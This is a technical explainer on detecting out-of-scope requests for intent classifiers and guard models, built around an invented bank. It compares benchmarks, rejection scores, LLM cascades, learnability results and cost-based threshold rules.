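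In the first row, BERT gets about 3% of the in-scope requests wrong and misses about 60% of the out-of-scope ones. Adding another 150 real out-of-scope requests raised recall by 19 points, while adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences did not help BERT's gate. Wikipedia sentences look so unlike requests to an assistant that a model can learn to reject them without learning much about which requests fall outside its intents.

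Some CLINC150 scores leave out the requests that fit none of the labels. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting texts into categories with language models, keeps these 1,000 out-of-scope requests as a "none" class but notes that two earlier papers dropped them.

### Near and far requests

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests have little to do with any one business. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards. To get out-of-scope requests that were closer to banking, they took the dataset's 15 banking intents and removed five that resembled the remaining ten. For example, "freeze account" became out of scope, while "account blocked" stayed in scope.

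They trained RoBERTa on five examples of each remaining intent. Its recall was 97.0% on far requests and 78.4% on near ones, with an in-scope accuracy of 83.8% in both tests. Precision also fell, from 92.9% to 78.6%, mostly because the far test had 1,000 out-of-scope requests and the near test had only 350. Both tests used the same 500 in-scope requests, and the precision figures imply that the model wrongly rejected about 75 of them in each test. With only 350 far requests, precision on the far test would have been about 82%.

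The team repeated the test on BANKING77, a dataset of 77 closely related banking intents, by removing 27 at random. With ten examples per intent, RoBERTa's recall was 94.0% on far requests and 79.1% on near ones. Its in-scope accuracy was 70.3% in the far test and 59.7% in the near test, because the team chose a separate threshold for each. A bank can't choose its threshold this way because it doesn't know in advance which kind of request is coming.

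*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which detects out-of-scope requests from a language model's internal activations, also found near requests substantially harder. It attributes this to different intents sharing large parts of their activation patterns.

### A test set for the bank

A useful test set for the invented bank has four groups:

| Group | Example | Correct output | Where to get it |
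|---|---|---|---|
| Far | "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | Unknown | CLINC150, after removing anything the bank supports |
| Near | "Can you raise my overdraft limit?" | Unknown | Staff who know the ten purposes, and old customer messages |
| Held-out purpose | "I never bought this and I want my money back" | Unknown | The bank's own examples of "dispute a charge" |
| Paraphrase | "Somebody's nicked my card" | Block a card | New wordings of in-scope requests |

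For the third group, the bank removes "dispute a charge" from the label set, retrains the classifier, and checks whether the new classifier rejects requests to dispute a charge. It can do the same for each of the other nine purposes. This takes little work because the bank already has the examples, but it tests ten slightly different classifiers rather than the one customers will use.

Rashwan and colleagues follow a larger version of this procedure. They keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents, treat the others as unknown, and repeat each setting with ten random seeds. They also add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to every test. When 75% of BANKING77's intents are known, about 19 are held out. Each has 40 test requests, so the test contains about 760 near requests from the held-out intents and 1,200 far ones from CLINC150. A classifier that caught 95% of the far requests and only 60%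 of the near ones would have a combined recall of 81%. The bank should therefore report recall separately for each group.

Holding out intents only works if the labels are distinct. BANKING77 has one intent for a card's arrival and another for its estimated delivery time, and "When will my new card get here?" could belong to either. If the test holds out one of the two, it may count a sensible choice of the other as a false acceptance. Staff should read the apparent failures before anyone tries to fix the model.

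The test includes paraphrases because a classifier that rejected everything would score perfectly on the other three groups. The paraphrases should contain the kinds of errors found in real input. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, turned 120 CLINC150 requests into synthetic speech, added noise, and transcribed the result with a speech recognition model. At the loudest noise level, the transcripts had errors in about 29% of their words. A simple word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. These figures count all errors together, so the bank would also need to record how many errors were rejections.

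Each group needs enough requests for a reasonably precise estimate. If the classifier catches 80 of 100 near requests, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 72% to 88%. With 320 of 400, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Rodrigues and Vas also ran the full CLINC150 test. They trained RoBERTa on the dataset's training examples, including the out-of-scope ones, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope". Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Claude. RoBERTa was more accurate on in-scope requests (96.0% against 89.2%), but Claude correctly identified 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa only 58.1%.

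The published recall and F1 scores are enough to work out the number of false rejections, about 11 for RoBERTa and 158 for Claude among 4,500 in-scope requests. Applied to the bank's daily traffic, the same error rates would give:

| Errors per day | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, out of 400 | 168 | 58 |
| False rejections, out of 9,600 | about 24 | about 340 |
| In-scope requests given the wrong purpose | about 360 | about 700 |

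Claude lets through 110 fewer out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa but makes over 600 more errors on in-scope ones. With ten purposes instead of 150, both models would probably confuse purposes less often. Rodrigues and Vas recommend Claude where out-of-scope handling is critical for safety, but at the bank that advice would hold only if a false acceptance did several times as much harm as one of the other errors. Claude also took about a second per request, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds.

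Near requests are harder for language models too. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) held out half the intents in three public datasets and three private ones from real applications. They gave GPT-4o ten examples of each intent in its prompt and compared it with a small trained classifier that rejected anything below a confidence of 0.9. The in-scope columns give the average F1 over the known intents.

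| Dataset | Classifier: recall | Classifier: in-scope F1 | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: in-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 56.0 | 95.9 | 87.1 | 94.8 |
| DSTC Finance | 78.5 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| BANKING77 | 42.5 | 92.7 | 54.9 | 90.6 |
| Private, banking | 81.7 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| Private, insurance | 85.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 91.1 |
| Private, telecoms | 86.3 | 66.3 | 78.6 | 78.0 |

The classifier has the higher recall on the last two datasets, but its low in-scope F1 suggests that it achieved this by rejecting many in-scope requests. It had only about five training examples per intent, so its confidence scores were rarely high. Giving GPT-4o up to 45 examples per intent did not raise its recall on BANKING77. Sali and Toraman suspect misleading intent names, noisy examples and requests that fit more than one intent, all problems that a better model would not fix.

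Recall also fell as the list of intents grew. On CLINC150, GPT-4o detected 91.0% of the unknown requests with 37 known intents and 78.1% with 112. On the insurance data, recall fell from 87.9% with 17 intents to 63.7% with 51. An unknown request has more labels to resemble when the list is longer, so the bank should repeat its test whenever it adds purposes.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In another setup, the small classifier proposed an intent and GPT-4o checked it. Changing the prompt from neutral to sceptical raised recall on BANKING77 from 62.7% to 84.0% but lowered in-scope F1 from 93.0 to 89.7. A language model's recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

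GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the best models have improved a lot since then, so current recall may well be higher. The effects of overlapping labels and long lists seem more likely to hold for newer models than the exact numbers do.

### The same test for guard models

For a guard model, the most important unknown requests are harmful ones that match no category in its policy. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a large test with many such requests. They collected more than 150 real policies from eight areas, including social media, finance and law, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote content that broke each rule. The researchers used a second prompt to make each violation harmless with as few changes as possible, for instance by turning a request to commit fraud into one about preventing it. The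 harmless versions serve the same purpose as the paraphrases in the bank's test, because a guard model that reacts only to the topic will wrongly flag them.

The team ran 19 guard models in their default configurations, so most of them applied their own built-in categories instead of the rules behind the test. This differs from giving a guard model the new policy in its prompt. On social media rules, the models averaged 0.701 precision and 0.479 recall. A single model with those scores would miss 52 of every 100 violations and wrongly flag about 20 of every 100 harmless items.

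Kang and colleagues call this a conservative bias, meaning that the models trade more misses for fewer false alarms. Gaps in coverage would produce the same pattern, and the differences between categories suggest that these gaps explain a good part of it. On Instagram's rules, the paper reports a mean F1 of 0.715 for hate speech, which nearly every guard model covers, and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The paper's scores for the 19 models average about 0.64 for hate speech, so 0.715 may be somewhat high, but the gap would still be wide.

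The finance results show three kinds of behaviour. The false alarm rates in this table are estimates from the published F1 and recall, assuming equal numbers of violations and harmless versions.

| Guard model | Violations caught | Harmless versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B), from IBM | 86% | about 4% |
| WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI | 77% | about 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta | 61% | about 47% |
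| Llama Guard 2, from Meta | 83% | about 73% |
| OpenAI's text-only moderation service | 0% | not calculable |

OpenAI's service caught no violations, most likely because its categories cover harms such as hate and violence, so a request for help with insider trading scores low on all of them. Llama Guard 2 had high recall, but it flagged almost as many harmless items as violations, so it was mainly detecting the subject. Granite Guardian and WildGuard distinguished violations from harmless items well. This shows that a guard model can handle specialised rules without being given their text, perhaps because its training covered similar harms.

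Newer versions of Llama Guard have improved unevenly. Mean F1 across the 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. A bank that upgrades its guard model should therefore compare the versions category by category.

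### Why the two failures look different

A guard model labels a harm that its policy doesn't cover "safe" by default, while an intent classifier without an unknown output picks the intent that the request resembles most, so their errors need different checks. For an intent classifier, a builder can count which intents receive the unknown requests. Zhang and colleagues found that their model sent near requests to a few particular intents. If half the bank's overdraft questions end up under "ask about loan rates", more training examples for that intent or a clearer definition might help. Customers will also notice when the wrong routine starts. But when a guard model wrongly answers "safe", the record looks exactly like that of a harmless request. The builder can find these errors only by testing each kind of harm separately, including harms that the policy does not mention.

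### The limits of chosen unknowns

These tests include only unknown requests that somebody thought of. CLINC150's unknown requests came from prompts and workers' mistakes, and held-out intents were common enough for a builder to have named them. Each harm in Poly-Guard may be missing from a guard model's list but already appears in somebody's policy, so the test can't include a harm that no organisation has yet written a rule about. Kang and colleagues say that most of those policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

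The builder also chooses the mix of near and far requests. RoBERTa's recall on CLINC150's banking intents is 97% when the test contains only far requests and 78% when it contains only near ones. Changing the proportions can produce any figure in between, and the result predicts recall in use only if the mix matches real traffic.

If a classifier correctly rejects all 300 unknown requests in a test, the usual statistical bound puts its miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for requests drawn in the same way as those 300. The bound doesn't cover requests about a new kind of fraud or a product that a competitor launches next month.

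Language models may have seen the requests and labels of public tests during training. CLINC150, for example, has been online since 2019. The private datasets of Sali and Toraman largely avoid this problem, but other researchers can't easily check the results.

The best remedy is a random sample of real requests, labelled by people who know the scope. At the bank, only 4% of requests are out of scope, so staff would have to read about 5,000 to find 200. Reading only the requests the classifier rejected would be much quicker but would leave out all the false acceptances.

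## Choosing a score that tells unknown requests from known ones

Some rejection scores need only the builder's existing classifier. Others need example out-of-scope requests or a language model, so they take more work to set up or more compute to run.

The arithmetic below compares two requests to the invented bank. "What rate would I pay on a car loan?" is in scope, and "Can you raise my overdraft limit?" is not. To keep the sums short, the classifier recognizes only three purposes: asking about loan rates, checking a balance and transferring money.

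### Softmax and energy

The simplest rejection score is one minus the top probability:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

If the car-loan question gets logits of 9, 5 and 4, their exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 55, which add up to 8,306. The top probability is 8,103/8,306, or 0.976, so the score is 0.024. If the overdraft question gets logits of 4, 0 and −1, the exponentials add up to 56.0 and the largest is 54.6, which gives the same top probability and score. The evidence for every purpose is much weaker for the overdraft question, but the score is the same because softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, which haven't changed.

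The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. It is minus the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The car-loan question has an energy of −log 8,306, or −9.02, and the overdraft question has an energy of −log 56.0, or −4.02. A request with higher energy looks more out of scope, so a threshold of −6 would accept the car-loan question and reject the overdraft question.

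Neither score needs extra data, and each added only about 0.1 milliseconds when Li and colleagues timed them on a language model that took 9.6 milliseconds per request.

Ordinary training doesn't directly control energy. Adding 5 to every logit changes the energy by 5 but leaves the training loss the same, so training doesn't ensure that known requests get low energy. An oddly worded request such as "my card's gone walkabout" may get low logits for every purpose, and the bank would then reject it.

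### Distance from known requests

Distance scores use the network's hidden representation of a request, the list of numbers that it computes before the logits. The builder averages the representations of each purpose's training examples to get a mean $\mu_k$. The builder also computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the examples spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from a representation $h$ to the nearest mean is

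$$M(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}$$

A real representation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. If the two vary independently, the formula divides each difference by the standard deviation in that direction. Suppose the examples about loan rates have a mean of (2, 1) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the other two means are much farther away.

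- The car-loan question is at (5, 1.5). It is 1.5 standard deviations away in the first direction and 1 in the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.80.
- The overdraft question is at (3, 3). It is 0.5 standard deviations away in the first direction and 4 in the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 4^2}$, or 4.03.

The overdraft question is the closer of the two in straight-line distance, at 2.24 compared with 3.04. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because known questions about loan rates rarely vary in the second direction.

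The Mahalanobis score needs labelled in-scope examples but no out-of-scope ones, and it added about 0.4 milliseconds in the same timing test. It typically fails because it reacts to unusual wording as well as to unsupported purposes. Li and colleagues showed this with 500 paraphrases of in-scope requests from BANKING77, using a threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary in-scope requests. The score rejected practically all of the paraphrases, which it should have accepted, but only 18% of requests from 39 unsupported intents. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and its style may differ from the original requests more than a real customer's would. Still, a bank that uses this score should check the paraphrase group of its test set first.

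The Mahalanobis score applies one threshold to every purpose, although some purposes are more varied than others. "Pay a bill" covers many kinds of request and "find a branch" very few. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, therefore fit a separate ball around the centre $c_k$ of each intent, with its own radius $\Delta_k$. A request is unknown if it falls outside every ball, which gives the score

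$$s(x) = \min_k \left( \lVert h - c_k \rVert - \Delta_k \right)$$

with a threshold of zero. The builder first trains the classifier on known intents and then fits the radii, again without out-of-scope examples. Training examples outside their ball push its boundary outwards, and examples inside pull it inwards. A follow-up, *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), describes the trade-off: a larger ball accepts more known requests but is also more likely to let in unknown ones.

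A ball extends equally far in all directions, so it can be a poor fit for a cluster that isn't round. In the example, a ball of radius 2.5 around the loan-rate mean would accept the overdraft question, at a distance of 2.24, and reject the car-loan question, at 3.04. The method therefore depends on a network that places each intent's examples in a compact, fairly round cluster.

### Training on invented unknowns

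DROID, the system by Rashwan and colleagues, draws no boundary around individual intents. It trains a classifier with one extra class for unknown requests, and its builders make most of the effort in producing examples for that class:

1. Two existing language encoders turn each request into numbers. One is general-purpose, and the builders adapt the other to unlabelled text from the domain.
2. A small network combines the two sets of numbers. The builders create artificial unknowns by mixing the representations of requests from two different intents, $\theta h_a + (1-\theta) h_b$, with $\theta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
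3. They add general-knowledge questions as more distant unknowns. Each pass through the training data uses about 500 examples of each kind.
4. In use, the system accepts the most likely intent only if its probability is at least 0.7.

The mixed examples lie between known intents, where confusing requests are likely to fall. A question about cancelling a transfer, for instance, might fall halfway between "check balance" and "transfer money". But the mixed examples don't correspond to real sentences, and customers may ask about things that don't lie between any two known intents.

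The table gives F1 scores on BANKING77 with three-quarters of its intents known.

| Method | F1, known intents | F1, unknown requests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top probability | 85.0 | 46.1 |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers | 75.5 | 33.4 |
| Extra class with invented unknowns | 85.1 | 59.9 |
| Adaptive decision boundary | 86.4 | 67.3 |
| The 2022 follow-up | 85.9 | 69.4 |
| DROID | 89.1 | 91.2 |

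Separate boundaries clearly improve on the top probability here, but DROID's lead is harder to interpret. DROID took its recipe for invented unknowns from the method in the third row, so the recipe alone can't explain a gap of 31 points. The encoders explain some of the gap. When Rashwan and colleagues replaced the adapted encoder with a general one, F1 on unknown requests fell from 90.5 to 83.8 in a comparable run. The rival methods used BERT, a different encoder, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rules.

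These results call for caution for three other reasons. The paper states that only in-scope data determined the threshold, but its description of the experiments adds 221 open-domain texts to the validation set. Its results table gives identical top-probability scores for two datasets, CLINC150 and StackOverflow, which looks like a copying error. The test also mixes near and far requests, so recall on near ones may be much lower than the F1 of 91 suggests.

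### A probe on a hidden layer

The gate that Li and colleagues built is a linear probe, a small classifier whose input is the hidden representation of an unchanged language model. The score is

$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the representation of the request's last token at layer $\ell$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. With weights of −0.5 and 2 and a constant of −3, the overdraft question at (3, 3) gets a logit of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. The car-loan question at (5, 1.5) gets a logit of −2.5 and a score of 0.08.

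The builder needs both in-scope and out-of-scope examples to train one probe for each layer of the language model. Li and colleagues then kept the layer whose probe best separated the two groups in development data. The last layer is not always the best, since it prepares the model to predict the next word. The probe added about 0.2 milliseconds to the 9.6 milliseconds the language model already took. For a bank that doesn't already run its requests through such a model, the added time would be the full 9.8 milliseconds.

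Li and colleagues compared the scores using an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives AUROC for five sets of in-scope text. The last column gives FPR@95 on BANKING77, which here is the share of in-scope requests rejected.

| Score | Trained on example unknowns | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | BANKING77 | FPR@95, BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
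| One minus top probability | No | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 97% |
| Energy | No | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.42 | nearly 100% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Single direction | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Linear probe | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 18% |

The single-direction score measures how far a request lies along the line from the average known request to the average unknown example. It uses the same examples as the probe, but it can't give each number in the representation its own weight. On BANKING77, it does only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance.

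Among the scores that don't use examples of unknown requests, the best one depends on the test. Mahalanobis distance separates film reviews and newsgroup posts from other text almost perfectly, while softmax and energy do better on CLINC150. All three do badly on BANKING77, where the unknown requests resemble the known ones. The energy figures for BANKING77 match those of another detector in the paper to four decimal places, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

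Even an FPR@95 of 18% would mean about 1,740 false rejections a day at the invented bank, compared with about 7,930 for the Mahalanobis score and 9,310 for the top probability. These figures assume that the bank's requests are as hard to separate as those in BANKING77. They may be easier, because the bank has only ten purposes.

### How much did the example unknowns help?

How much the probe's lead over softmax shows depends on how close its example unknowns were to the unknown test requests. Li and colleagues say in their appendix that they took these examples from the training split of BANKING77's out-of-scope intents. The 38 in-scope intents and the 39 out-of-scope intents in the test make up all 77, so the example unknowns must have come from the same 39 intents as the unknown test requests, though with different wording.

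This makes 0.96 a fair estimate only for unknown requests of a familiar kind. A probe that the bank trains on overdraft questions may well recognise a new overdraft question, but the result doesn't show that it would recognise its first question about travel insurance.

Another result in the paper makes the figure look less reliable. In a comparison of scores on the chosen hidden layer, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.45 on the same split of BANKING77 and caught 4% of the unknown requests. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70, close to its 0.67 in the main table. Li and colleagues don't explain why the probe did so much worse. The example unknowns may have been different, which wouldn't affect the Mahalanobis distance because it doesn't use them, but this is a guess.

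Softmax and energy scores were also at a disadvantage because an unmodified Llama 2 has no outputs for banking intents. Its softmax presumably covers possible next words instead. The top probability from a trained intent classifier is a different quantity and could do better.

A builder can test the probe more strictly by holding out whole kinds of unknown request. The bank might train on questions about overdrafts, mortgages and the weather, test on questions about insurance, and then rotate the groups. If recall drops sharply on the held-out group, the probe has mostly learned the particular examples.

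AUROC can also be misleading when the bank has to choose a threshold. In another test, newsgroup posts were in scope and sentences from a language-understanding benchmark were the unknowns. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.84 and the probe had 0.75. But at a threshold meant to reject about 5% of in-scope posts, the Mahalanobis score caught almost none of the unknown sentences, while the probe caught 40%. This can happen when a small group of odd in-scope posts scores higher than nearly all the unknowns. A comparison of scores should therefore include recall at a false rejection rate the bank could accept.

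### A language model that chooses from a list

A language model that receives the request $x$ and a list of candidate intents plus "out of scope" picks the option with the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{\text{candidates, out of scope}\}} P(y \mid x, \text{candidates})$$

If the interface returns the model's probabilities, the probability of "out of scope" can be the rejection score. Otherwise the builder sees only the model's choice and has to adjust the wording of the prompt instead of a threshold. The method needs clear intent names or descriptions, and each request requires a call to a language model.

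Shortening the list of intents saves money, but its effect on accuracy varies. Sali and Toraman used text similarity to select the five intents nearest to each request and gave GPT-4o only those. On BANKING77, recall fell from 66.0% to 58.9% when the list contained only names, and rose from 54.9% to 58.6% when it included ten examples of each intent. Perhaps the names of five similar intents all look plausible, and the examples help the model reject all five when none fits.

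Simplifying the decision helped weaker models most. When Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was given examples and had to choose among all the known intents in CLINC150, it caught 56.8% of unknown requests. When a small classifier proposed one intent and Llama only had to confirm or reject it, Llama caught 95.1%, close to GPT-4o's 96.8%. On the private insurance data, the same change raised Llama's rate from 55.6% to 72.5%. Both models are old, but simplifying the decision may still let a builder use a cheaper model.

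Even in this design, the language model checks every request, including those the small classifier is confident about. Sali and Toraman suggest calling the language model only when the classifier is unsure.

### Sending only uncertain requests to the language model

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built such a cascade at Telepathy Labs, a company that makes dialogue systems. It works as follows:

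1. DistilBERT, a small and fast classifier, assigns every request to a known intent. It has no unknown output.
2. A second step measures how unusual the request is. It tries to rebuild the request's representation by combining typical representations from the training data, and the remaining error is the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's intent.
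4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters receives the request and descriptions of the three likeliest intents. It chooses one of them or "out of scope".

The team trained Llama for the last step with only five requests per intent. Each request appeared twice. One version listed DistilBERT's three candidate intents, with the correct intent as the answer. The other listed three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the answer. This gave the team training examples for rejection without collecting any real out-of-scope requests.

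The team tested the cascade on three public datasets from live chatbots and on 6,492 requests from its own users. The table gives the overall F1 scores for the trained Llama.

| Requests sent to Llama | Average of three public datasets | The company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| A moderate number | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| Many | 0.761 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 |

Sending every request to Llama was no better than sending only the uncertain ones, because DistilBERT handles ordinary requests well. Without training, the average on the public datasets never rose above 0.628, and F1 on the company's data fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as more requests went to Llama. When all of the company's requests went to Llama, training raised recall on out-of-scope requests from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the rejections were wrong.

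The first threshold limits what the whole cascade can catch, since an unknown request that never reaches Llama keeps an ordinary label. On Curekart, a dataset from a seller of fitness supplements, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope requests reached Llama, depending on the threshold. At the bank, which gets 400 out-of-scope requests a day, 120 would never reach Llama at the 70% rate, and 16 would never reach it at the 96% rate. The lowest threshold sent 96% of Curekart's out-of-scope requests to Llama, but the cascade's final recall was 74%, so most of the requests it missed were ones Llama had checked and failed to flag.

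Zaera and colleagues don't report response times or prices, so the savings are uncertain. If the bank sent 30% of its 10,000 daily requests to the language model, it would pay for 3,000 calls instead of 10,000. At the speeds Rodrigues and Vas measured, 2.4 milliseconds for a small classifier and about a second for Claude Haiku 4.5, the average wait would fall from about a second to roughly 0.3 seconds, but customers with uncertain requests would still wait about a second.

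### Why no score detects every kind of unknown

Better methods can raise these numbers, but there is a mathematical limit to what any method can guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a method that trains only on in-scope examples can learn to detect unknown inputs in general. They counted the problem as learnable if a single method's error approaches the best achievable error as its training data grows. This must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration, not just the ones in a benchmark.

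The answer is no if the combinations include some in which the same input can be either known or unknown. Suppose "How long does it take?" makes up 1% of the bank's in-scope requests, from customers making transfers, and 10% of its out-of-scope requests, from customers who want a mortgage. On a normal day with 10,000 requests, 4% of them out of scope, 96 in-scope and 40 out-of-scope customers send this message, so accepting it causes fewer errors. If out-of-scope requests rose to 20% of the same traffic, 80 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope customers would send it, and rejecting it would cause fewer errors. The in-scope training data is the same in both cases, so no method can learn the right decision from it.

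Removing the overlap is not enough. The longer version of the work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- The family of classifiers has limited flexibility, in the sense that there is a largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition.
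- For every possible input, at least one classifier in the family would reject it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

A finite set of examples fits many different scopes. An unseen request about overdrafts could be in scope but missing from the training data, or it could be out of scope. A method that uses only the training data must treat it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The 2024 paper proves similar results for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not be enough to solve the problem.

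The third condition doesn't apply to text messages of limited length, because there are only finitely many of them. Detection is then learnable if the family of classifiers is flexible enough. But an alphabet of 30 characters allows about $10^{295}$ messages of 200 characters, so the bank could never collect enough examples for this result to help.

Assumptions about the unknown requests help much more. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, first strengthened the negative result by proving that a lack of overlap is not enough, even with unlimited flexibility and no fixed limit on the number of training examples. They then showed that detection becomes learnable if every unknown input lies more than a distance $\tau$, specified in advance, from all the known ones. Their rule accepts an input only if it is within $\tau$ of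 a training example. Under this assumption, the rule never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the training examples fill in the known region.

Far requests may satisfy this assumption reasonably well, which fits the near-perfect scores on film reviews and newsgroup posts. The BANKING77 results suggest that near requests don't. In those results, the Mahalanobis distance was larger for paraphrases of supported requests than for requests for unsupported services, the reverse of what the rule requires.

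These theorems don't predict how often a detector will fail on the bank's real traffic. They also concern methods that learn only from in-scope examples. Examples of unknown requests and a written scope give the classifier more information, but only about the kinds of request they cover. Fang and colleagues conclude that builders shouldn't expect a universal detector and should design different detectors for different situations.

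### Which score to use

The bank can start with softmax and energy scores, since both use outputs the classifier already produces, and measure them on the far, near, held-out and paraphrase groups of its test set. If they miss too many near requests, the bank can train a probe once staff have labeled enough rejections and random samples. A cascade is worth the added complexity if most requests are routine and the difficult ones can tolerate a one-second delay.

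| Score | What it needs | Added cost per request | Typical failure | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | A trained classifier | Almost none | High confidence on near requests | As a baseline, or when a wrong label does little harm |
| Energy | A trained classifier | Almost none | Training doesn't control the level of the logits | As a second baseline at no extra cost |
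| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled in-scope examples | About 4% of a language model's running time | Rejects unusual wording | When unknown requests are mostly far |
| Adaptive decision boundary | Labelled in-scope examples and a second training step | Small | Round boundaries fit some intents badly | When intents vary widely in breadth and there are no example unknowns |
| DROID | In-scope examples, unlabelled domain text and invented unknowns | Two encoders and a small network | Real unknowns may not resemble invented ones | When the system must stay small and the builder can train it |
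| Linear probe | In-scope and out-of-scope examples | About 1.5%, if the language model already runs | New kinds of unknown request | When the bank has realistic near examples |
| Language model with a list | Clear intent names, ideally with examples | One call for every request | Overlapping intents and long lists | When the scope changes often or training data is scarce |
| Cascade | A small classifier, an uncertainty score and a language model | One call for each uncertain request | Confident mistakes never reach the language model | When traffic is heavy and mostly routine |

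## Setting the rejection threshold

A rejection score only ranks requests, so the bank must still choose the score above which its assistant rejects a request. It can calculate this threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is, or it can fix the share of in-scope requests it is willing to reject. The first method gives better decisions if the bank knows the relevant probabilities, which it rarely does. The second requires much less knowledge and provides a narrow guarantee.

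### Starting from costs

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes the penalties for a correct label, a wrong label and a rejection. The penalty for a rejection has to be higher than for a correct label and lower than for a wrong one. Otherwise, the classifier should reject everything or nothing.

Suppose the bank assigns a loss of 0 to a correct label, 10 to a wrong label and 1 to a rejection, because the customer has to try again. If the top label has a chance $r$ of being wrong, acting on it has an expected loss of $10r$, while rejecting has a loss of 1. The bank should therefore reject when $10r > 1$, or when the chance of error exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss for a rejection divided by the loss for a wrong label. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*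 (2020) gives it as optimal when the losses are fixed.

Some wrong labels do more harm than others. For that case, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the loss from rejecting with the average loss from the best available label. Suppose a customer asks "Can I move £300 to my savings?", and the probability is 0.93 for "transfer money" and 0.07 for "check balance", since the customer may only want to know whether there is enough in the account. If starting an unwanted transfer has a loss of 30 and wrongly choosing "check balance" has a loss of 10, the average loss is 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 for "transfer money" and 0.93 × 10 = 9.3 for "check balance". Rejecting has a loss of 1, so the bank should reject or ask, even though the top label has only a 7% chance of being wrong.

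### Why softmax scores break the rule

Chow's rule needs the true probability of error. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimates were far off. Builders can check and improve those estimates, but even perfectly accurate softmax scores are the wrong input, because they are calculated as if every request fits one of the labels.

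Suppose a request has a top score of 0.97 and a 30% chance of being out of scope. The top label is correct only if the request is in scope and the label is right, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.97, or about 0.68, so the chance of error is about 0.32. Chow's rule with the raw score would accept this request because 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, which is below 0.1. The expected loss would be 3.2 instead of the 0.3 calculated from the score.

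The error can also reverse the order of two requests. Suppose two requests each have a true probability of 0.6 of meaning "transfer money". The first has a 0.4 probability of meaning "pay a bill". The second has a 0.02 probability of meaning "pay a bill" and a 0.38 probability of matching no purpose. Softmax gives the first a top score of 0.6 and the second a top score of 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97. Both labels have a 40% chance of being wrong, but a threshold between these scores would reject the first request, which is in scope, and accept the second, which has a 38% chance of being out of scope.

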